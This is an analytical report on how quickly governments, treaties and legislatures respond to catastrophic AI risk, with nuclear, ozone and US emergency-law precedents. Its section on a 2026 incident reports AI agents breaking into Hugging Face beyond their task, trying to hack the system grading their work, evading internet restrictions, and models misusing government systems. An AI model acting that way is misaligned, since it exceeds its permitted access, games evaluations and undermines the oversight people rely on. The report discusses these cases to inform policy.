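Government employees have been quick to start using AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reported that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than the project had assumed in its scenario. A department can buy access to an existing product without first building the expertise to judge it.

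How often officials use AI is a poor measure of how well a government can manage catastrophic risk. An official who summarises letters with a chatbot learns little about whether a frontier model could evade its developer's controls. Agencies need specialists to assess that, and must compete for them with companies that pay far more.

In March 2025 the US government closed 18F, an in-house team of software specialists. In December it announced the Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The announcement shows that a government can decide quickly to hire, but it doesn't yet show that the posts will be filled. OSHA's major standards took far longer than two years on average, so many recruits could leave before a rule they worked on was finished. The slow appointment of enforcement bodies under the EU's AI Act also suggests that governments build the capacity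 to oversee AI more slowly than their staff start to use it.

### The dispute over "AI as Normal Technology"

Institutions may have longer to adapt to AI if they are slow to use it as well as to regulate it. Narayanan takes this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. He expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He recommends that policymakers improve resilience and promote the spread of AI.

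Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. They think both benefits and risks come mainly from that later use, so even very fast progress in methods would not transform society at the same speed. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes. The AI Futures Project quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence in its reply.

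A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals shows why caution can be sensible. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it appeared accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, however, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that tried the tool on a few wards first could limit the damage. If most AI spreads this way, societies will see many of its faults while the harm is still small.

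The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest set the pace of adoption. A hospital must hold meetings, sign a contract and train staff to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a question into a chatbot without asking anyone. More importantly for catastrophic risk, the reply argues that AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own models, so they can put a new one to work on AI research at once. The AI Futures Project expects this to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 reply. A very dangerous system could then exist inside a company before hospitals or ministries had adopted even its predecessors.

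Evidence on adoption since then is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations used AI. This favours the AI Futures Project's view of how quickly people try AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already distinguished trying a tool from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

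Medicine still offers some evidence that change is slow. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet it has 55% more radiologists than it did about nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. A leading hospital can therefore use AI widely without replacing its radiologists. The example is weaker evidence of what more capable systems will do. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not prove that AI will continue to develop like earlier technologies.

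Events inside AI companies support the opposing view. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so hospitals and ministries could not have learned of the danger by using it first. Neither event was a catastrophe, and faster progress at one company is far from the runaway cycle the AI Futures Project predicts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's whole view of AI because one product disappoints, and the same caution applies to one alarming incident.

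The slow spread of AI can give people time to deal with dangers that require widespread reliance on it, such as companies and governments gradually leaving important decisions to AI. It gives much less protection against a single dangerous system in a laboratory, or against an attacker who needs only one capable model. It can also make an attack worse, because utilities and hospitals that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to use it to defend themselves.

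## How long international agreements take

A country can protect its power grid by itself, but it cannot make another country's laboratories test their models. Some catastrophic AI risks cross borders. If terrorists in one country used a model without safeguards to design a disease, the disease would spread to other countries, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to computers abroad. Other risks arise between states, for instance if AI agents break into a rival's military network and the rival's generals mistake this for a deliberate attack. A government that restricts only its own developers bears the whole burden while rivals may catch up, so it may accept limits only if others do.

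### The steps of an agreement

| Step | What states have to do | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the danger | Accept that the risk is serious and that none of them can manage it alone | Evidence, and trust in the other side's experts |
| Negotiation | Settle who gives up what, in which order, and who checks | Trust, and the technical means of checking |
| Signature | Approve a text in public | Leaders' politics |
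| Ratification | Get consent at home, often from a parliament | Domestic politics |
| Verification | Declare, measure and inspect | Technical means, and permission to use them |
| Compliance | Keep the rules and respond to breaches | Trust and domestic politics |

Countries usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it before it becomes binding. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting have to consent, so a minority can block a treaty that the president has signed. Leaders can avoid ratification by making a political commitment instead. The United States and the Soviet Union did this to set up a crisis hotline, which was working in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a later leader can easily drop a political commitment.

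People who want international limits on AI disagree about which kind of agreement is realistic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for worldwide treaties with their own inspection agencies, and the view that states could not ratify and implement such treaties in the short to medium term. Some proposals start with a treaty between two states, which needs fewer parties to agree.

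### Nuclear weapons: from 1945 to 1970

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

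The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards, the reverse of the American plan. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other to keep its word. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never put it into effect. In August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

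Inspectors in the 1940s would have struggled to find a hidden nuclear plant, but better instruments would not have settled the dispute over who had to disarm first. Stalin was also determined to have a bomb, and historians still disagree about whether the American or the Soviet government wanted the deal enough to make it.

Governments later pursued a narrower goal, which Ireland proposed in 1958: an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did not put forward draft treaties until 1965, and they disagreed for two more years, mainly over whether West Germany might share control of NATO's weapons. They produced identical drafts in August 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate postponed its vote until March 1969. The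 treaty entered into force in March 1970. France and China, which had tested their first bombs by then, did not join until 1992.

Effective inspection took even longer. At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency approved stronger inspections in 1997, but each state decides whether to accept them.

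### Ozone: from 1974 to 1989

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but formal treaty talks began only in 1982. They led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

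Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Talks on cuts opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following September. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss.

| Interval | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
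|---|---|---|
| First warning to serious talks | 20 years (August 1945 to August 1965) | 12½ years (June 1974 to December 1986) |
| Serious talks to signature | 34 months (to July 1968) | 9½ months (to September 1987) |
| Signature to entry into force | 20 months (to March 1970) | 15½ months (to January 1989) |

In both cases, most of the time passed before serious talks began, though deciding when talks became serious takes some judgment. Proportionally, the two cases differed most in the negotiation, which went more than three times as fast for ozone. Ratification took over a year in both. Two treaties are too few to establish a normal duration.

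The Montreal Protocol took 25 months from the first negotiating session on cuts to its entry into force. The window in the earlier example with four-month doublings was 24 months, so even this unusually quick treaty would have taken effect a month too late, assuming governments had started serious talks at the moment of the warning.

### Why ozone moved faster, and how far AI is similar

Only a few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world market, and the United States and Western Europe produced most of the total, so negotiators knew whose consent they needed. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with most leading developers in the United States and China and only a few firms able to make the most advanced chips. The resemblance weakens as costs fall and open-weight models spread. A larger difference is that the US and Chinese governments both see AI as a source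 of military strength, which CFCs were not.

Industry could also replace CFCs. Spray cans could use other propellants at once, but substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam were still in development in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them, and a treaty was likely to create one. An AI company can replace a dangerous model with a safer, weaker one, which may be enough for many customers. But a government that wants the most capable system in the world has no substitute for it. States may therefore find it easier to give up particular uses, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, than to limit capability in general.

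The third advantage was that members could change the targets quickly, which allowed negotiators to accept a weak first version. If members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered with a two-thirds vote, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. In June 1990, less than three years after signing, they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

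An AI treaty could copy this procedure, and would need to, because limits on training computation go out of date quickly. But the United States and China would probably insist on a veto over any change, since they could lose far more from a stricter limit than they did from a stricter CFC target. It is also harder to know what to limit, because a tonne of CFC-12 did the same damage whoever made it, while two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do.

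### What states have agreed on AI

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was the first step towards an agreement. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but say that most risk management remains voluntary. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave less attention to safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India hosted the next summit a year later.

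The shared view also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of their advisory panel.

| Date | Announcement | Binding duty on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Countries at Bletchley Park recognise the risks of frontier AI | None |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | None specific to general-purpose models |
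| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| September 2026 | United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | None |
| November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China | None so far |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Its duties on risk cover AI systems in general. Eight of the study's 20 jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it, but doing so gave none of them a duty specific to general-purpose AI.

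The most important talks for frontier AI are between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead them as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and held a first session in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

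Setting up a telephone line for AI incidents is easier than creating the rules for using it. The consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The first step depends on domestic lawmaking, which is itself slow. The 1963 nuclear hotline needed neither step because the governments controlled the missiles, but a company's AI agent could break into a foreign hospital before the company's own government knew about it.

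Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They also have not said whether an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute would count as involved.

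Trump also promised joint guardrails, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no content and no date for negotiating them. The promise was still a marked change of position. On 1 September, Stan (2026) had reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press the other large economies not to create new bodies to oversee AI. In the nuclear and ozone cases, governments spent most of the time becoming willing to negotiate, but a leader can evidently change his mind in under three months. Writing a text that two rivals can sign is different work, and they had not published one by early December.

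Opinions differ on how much further the United States and China can go. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to combine coordination on safety with strict export controls. The controls may give China a reason to bargain, but they also make it easier for Beijing to see American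 safety proposals as another way to hold it back.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit of November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. It would cover human control, reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, adds that few people know what form the compact would take and that it needs American and Chinese approval. If states agree to it at the summit, they will have taken four years to get from the Bletchley declaration to a set of safeguards, which may not be binding.

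### Whether better verification would help

Verifying a limit on AI is partly a technical problem. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and only a few firms make the chips, so inspectors could count much of the hardware. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Letting inspectors in could expose trade and military secrets. The Soviet Union resisted nuclear inspection because of the same fear of spying. A device that confirmed compliance without revealing anything else would remove that obstacle.

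The history of nuclear test bans shows how much such a device might achieve. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. In early 1963 it asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer, in final talks that took less than two weeks, the two countries left underground tests out of the ban and agreed to prohibit all others, which each could detect from a distance.

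Over the following decades, seismologists learned to detect underground tests much better, and in 1996 states signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. Yet 30 years later the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Some senators doubted that it was verifiable, but others worried about maintaining American weapons without tests, a concern that better monitoring could not have resolved.

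Negotiators can reach agreements faster when they can reuse existing verification methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI, partly because of its detailed verification. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate it, with a long break in the middle. Its successor, New START, reused many of the same methods and took about one year. The Cold War had ended in the meantime, so reusing the methods explains only part of the difference.

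Verification does not ensure compliance. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the United States left a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Detecting a breach gave the United States grounds to leave but no way to make Russia comply.

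Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 34 of the 295 months between Hiroshima and the treaty's entry into force. If perfect verification had eliminated all 34, the whole process would have been about 12% shorter. Reliable verification might also have persuaded governments to start talking sooner, since a state that can detect cheating needs less trust, and the reduction would then have been larger. But when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory in the late 1980s, after decades of refusal, the main change was a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, rather than new monitoring technology.

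Researchers can do technical work before governments are ready to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore recommends starting preparatory measures now. An international group of seismologists began designing a monitoring network in 1976, 18 years before formal talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened.

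## When societies respond quickly

Governments that took decades to agree on nuclear treaties have passed major domestic laws within weeks. These laws are the best evidence against the claim that social responses take a long time. If a frightened legislature can act in a month, even the 18-month window in the timing model is more than enough time, and responses are usually slow mainly because nobody is frightened yet.

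### Three laws passed within weeks

| US law | Trigger | President signs | Days | Final Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | 98 to 1 |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | 74 to 25 |
| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 | 96 to 0 |

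The Patriot Act gave investigators wider powers to tap phones, carry out searches and obtain business records. The Bush administration sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks. It could move that quickly partly because the Justice Department had already asked for some of the same powers in the 1990s, and Congress had refused.

Treasury officials were also prepared in 2008. In April, five months before Lehman failed, they wrote an emergency plan for the banks called "Break the Glass". In September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day, and the House passed a revised bill by the end of the week.

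The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion, largely through existing institutions. The tax authority sent money to households, state offices paid the unemployed, and banks lent to small firms under an expanded loan programme. Creating a new agency for any of this would have taken months.

In all three cases the harm was obvious, officials had drafts or old programmes to work from, and most legislators agreed that the government had to act. Agreement is the hardest of these conditions to prepare in advance, and in 2008 it took a market crash to produce a majority in the House. An agency that already has the necessary powers can act even faster. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion under a law from the 1930s.

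The intervals in the table depend heavily on the choice of trigger, and these responses look much slower when measured from the first public signs of danger. American officials confirmed the country's first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, 67 days before the CARES Act. The financial crisis was visible in August 2007, almost 14 months before the rescue.

The laws meant to prevent another financial crisis also took far longer than the rescue. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation, 22 months after Lehman failed. Regulators then needed another 41 months to finish one of its best-known rules, a limit on banks' trading with their own money. By then the panic had passed, and the banks had recovered enough to lobby against the details.

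Airport security is a better precedent for the view that prevention can be fast. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the September 2001 attacks, and a year later federal staff were screening passengers at more than 400 airports. A recruit could learn to operate a baggage scanner in weeks. An AI inspectorate would need far fewer people, but few people can yet judge whether a frontier model is safe.

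### Why policy changes in bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology for species that stay much the same for long periods and then evolve rapidly.

In their explanation, a legislature can debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of officials, committee members and lobbyists. Policy within such a group is stable because people who might object are busy with something else. An accident or a scandal can bring in outsiders, who take the dispute to other committees, the courts or state governments. Their involvement attracts more attention, and the old arrangement may collapse quickly.

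American nuclear power is one example. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress promoted it with little opposition. Critics gained attention in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and Congress abolished both bodies. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

John Kingdon gave a related account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that usually flow separately:

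- problems that people want the government to solve
- proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier
- politics, including elections, the public mood and the views of those in power

A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of government allows someone to bring together a problem, a proposal and political support. It may close soon afterwards because the public loses interest, politicians believe they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal. The Treasury's plan of April 2008 is an example of a proposal that was ready before the window opened.

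On both accounts, delay comes more from a lack of attention or of ready proposals than from the time procedure takes, so the response lag varies. A country with a finished draft and an alarmed public might need only weeks to pass a law that would otherwise take years.

Later work on punctuated equilibrium still gives procedure a role. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen (2003) compared American institutions and found that change came in sharper bursts where it was harder for an institution to act. Committees, vetoes and other hurdles hold back small changes until the pressure is great enough to overcome them, so the same procedures can explain why a law takes a long time to come and why it then passes suddenly.

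Neither theory predicts when the burst will come. People can also easily identify a window after a law has passed, or decide after a failure that the window was never open. The events of 2026 are a fairer test because the problem, the proposals and the politics were on record before anyone knew the outcome.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, although nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it was the kind of visible warning that should start a response.

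The table counts days from 11 July, when the attack began.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 38 | None |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pausing some higher-risk training | 51 | None |
| 29 September | Trump and six company heads sign the White House Accord | 80 | None |
| 9 October | White House task force calls incident reporting compulsory | 90 | Unclear, with no stated penalty |
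| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 | Binding, but only on the handover of evidence |
| 4 December | Congress still has no agreed frontier safety bill | 146 | None |

The companies moved first because they could stop their own training without anyone else's consent. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. A company can begin a pause like these within days of an incident, but it also decides when to end it.

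Amodei called for slower development across the industry on 12 September. Alberto, who writes about AI on The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him, while Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". About two months after the attack, company heads had broadly agreed in public on slowing down, but not on how much to slow down.

The White House Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes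 any faults. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company could choose an undemanding auditor or method.

The signatories set the first deadlines only on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. If they meet these deadlines, the auditors will be in place less than six months after the attack. That is quick compared with the AI Act, although a company that missed a deadline would not break any law.

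Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which showed how fast an executive can make a demand. On 9 October, Anthropic told the task force's leaders that its models had misused government and other systems during testing. One model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications. The same day, the task force declared that reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional" for all AI companies. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

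The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of the risks and discussed no new laws or rules. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, seven months after the attack.

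The FTC could compel companies to answer because it already had the legal power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Its inquiry became public on 30 September, in reports such as Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the inquiry to the summer. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the inquiry itself was probably not a response to the attack.

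The October demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. They focused on possible harm to consumers. A company that misled its customers about safety could face legal action, but the demands did not require anyone to test a model or delay its release.

The Justice Department was also using existing powers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that set up a group to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group's tasks include developing guidance for prosecutors and advising on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

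By early December, the attack had led to no new federal statute on frontier AI safety. The main binding duties on developers, such as those in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, predated the attack. The government may still have had more control over developers than the law gave it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a new Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. An informal arrangement like this can start quickly, but a president can drop it without asking Congress.

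### What was missing in Congress

Public concern was not lacking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans in a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. Around eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

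Most Americans probably wanted slower AI development before the attack. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow AI down in July 2023. The think tank behind that poll favours caution, and its question was different, so the two percentages cannot show a trend. They do suggest that a majority can hold an opinion for three years without getting a law. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this as long as the subject gets little attention.

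Attention did increase in 2026. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Some may have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than losing control of AI.

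Congress also had proposals. Members had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act within two weeks of the attack. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and proposals to address it, but political conditions did not favor legislation. Trump opposed regulation, his party's leaders controlled both chambers, and an election was approaching. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was almost no chance left of passing a law before the election.

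A different bill shows that procedure was not the main obstacle. In September 2026 Senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. As introduced, it changed how the federal government issues permits and directed energy regulators to protect customers from the costs of data centres. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance it, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed it on 3 December. Congress therefore took about three months at most to pass a complicated law that both parties wanted, even with an election during that time.

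That supports the objection, since Congress could move quickly once its members agreed. But a widely publicised warning, concerned voters and available drafts had not produced the same agreement on frontier safety in five months. The opportunity to legislate may have come late. Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the Congress that meets in January.

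The size of the harm probably matters most. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the pandemic closed schools and businesses across the country. Reluctant legislators have much less reason to compromise after a break-in that injured nobody.

### The costs of speed

Legislators who write a law in two weeks make mistakes they might have caught in six months. Government auditors found that the tax authority had sent nearly $1.4 billion in pandemic payments to dead people by the end of April 2020. In 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion from two pandemic loan programmes, about 17% of the money, might have gone to fraudsters. The agency put the likely fraud at $36 billion. Even if the higher figure is correct, Congress may still have been right to hurry, because slower payments would have bankrupted more honest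 firms.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed nearly all of them. The National Security Agency used one, which covered business records, to collect data on Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. The provision lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after Congress passed it. Britain's Parliament passed a terrorism law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. It called the law's provisions temporary but kept versions of them in force for over 25 years.

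Quick responses also get less scrutiny. In October 2001 a House committee unanimously approved a version of the Patriot Act with more limits on surveillance. House leaders replaced it with another text, which the House passed the same day. Congress scrutinized the bank rescue more effectively. In under two weeks, it removed a clause from Paulson's three-page proposal that would have prevented any court from reviewing his decisions, and it added oversight bodies. Legislators can therefore catch the worst faults even in a brief review, if they insist on one.

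A rushed AI law could make comparable errors. It might focus on the last incident and miss a more dangerous one, or use a technical threshold that soon goes out of date. A broad power to block models could also let a president punish a company for political reasons. These dangers are a reason to debate emergency powers before a crisis, when legislators can still remove clauses like Paulson's without the pressure of a market crash.

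### When the first harm cannot be repaired

The three American laws all came after the harm that prompted them. Congress could compensate people, rescue banks and try to prevent another attack, because the country and its institutions had survived. A lasting loss of human control might leave nobody able to respond. If a society waits for such a harm before acting, the warning point in the timing model coincides with the danger point, so D is zero and even a 14-day response is too slow.

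Suppose the first major AI disaster had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) of being beyond repair. A legislature that passed a perfect law the next morning could prevent every later disaster, but it would not reduce that first risk.

Quick responses can still help if smaller incidents come before a catastrophe. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody, yet the US nuclear regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for 11 months. Nuclear companies set up their own inspection body before the end of the year. The regulator could act quickly because every reactor already needed a licence. No American agency had a comparable statutory power over frontier models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

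The time between a small incident and a disastrous one may also be short. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, so by September 2027 at the latest, a similar swarm could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one developer's forecast, and damage on that scale would probably still be recoverable.

Hashim and colleagues consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills before Congress, and say most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once, those measures would begin in July 2028. The Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but would have to recognise a dangerous model in time to use that power.

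## Whether faster AI development raises or lowers catastrophic risk

A law that takes effect in July 2028 does not protect people from a model that a company trains in 2027. Slower AI development would leave more time for the law to take effect, but people would also be exposed for longer to other dangers, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and the AI systems already in use. Slower development lowers catastrophic risk only if the extra preparation reduces that risk by more than the extra exposure adds to it.

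### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether it would be good to speed up all technical and economic development at once. He imagined a lever that speeds up large changes in the human condition but leaves the pace of everyday life unchanged. Pulling it would produce the same mismatch between the two as fitting a century of discoveries into ten years.

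His answer depends on the kind of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a society remains in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because every year they exist brings some chance of war. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving from one technological level to the next and ends once the move is complete. Switching on the first AI system that far exceeds human ability would carry a transition risk.

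Faster progress lowers the total danger from a state risk. Suppose a society faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until better technology makes it safe. If that takes 40 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%, but if it takes 20 years, the chance is under 10%. A transition risk may not shrink this way. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

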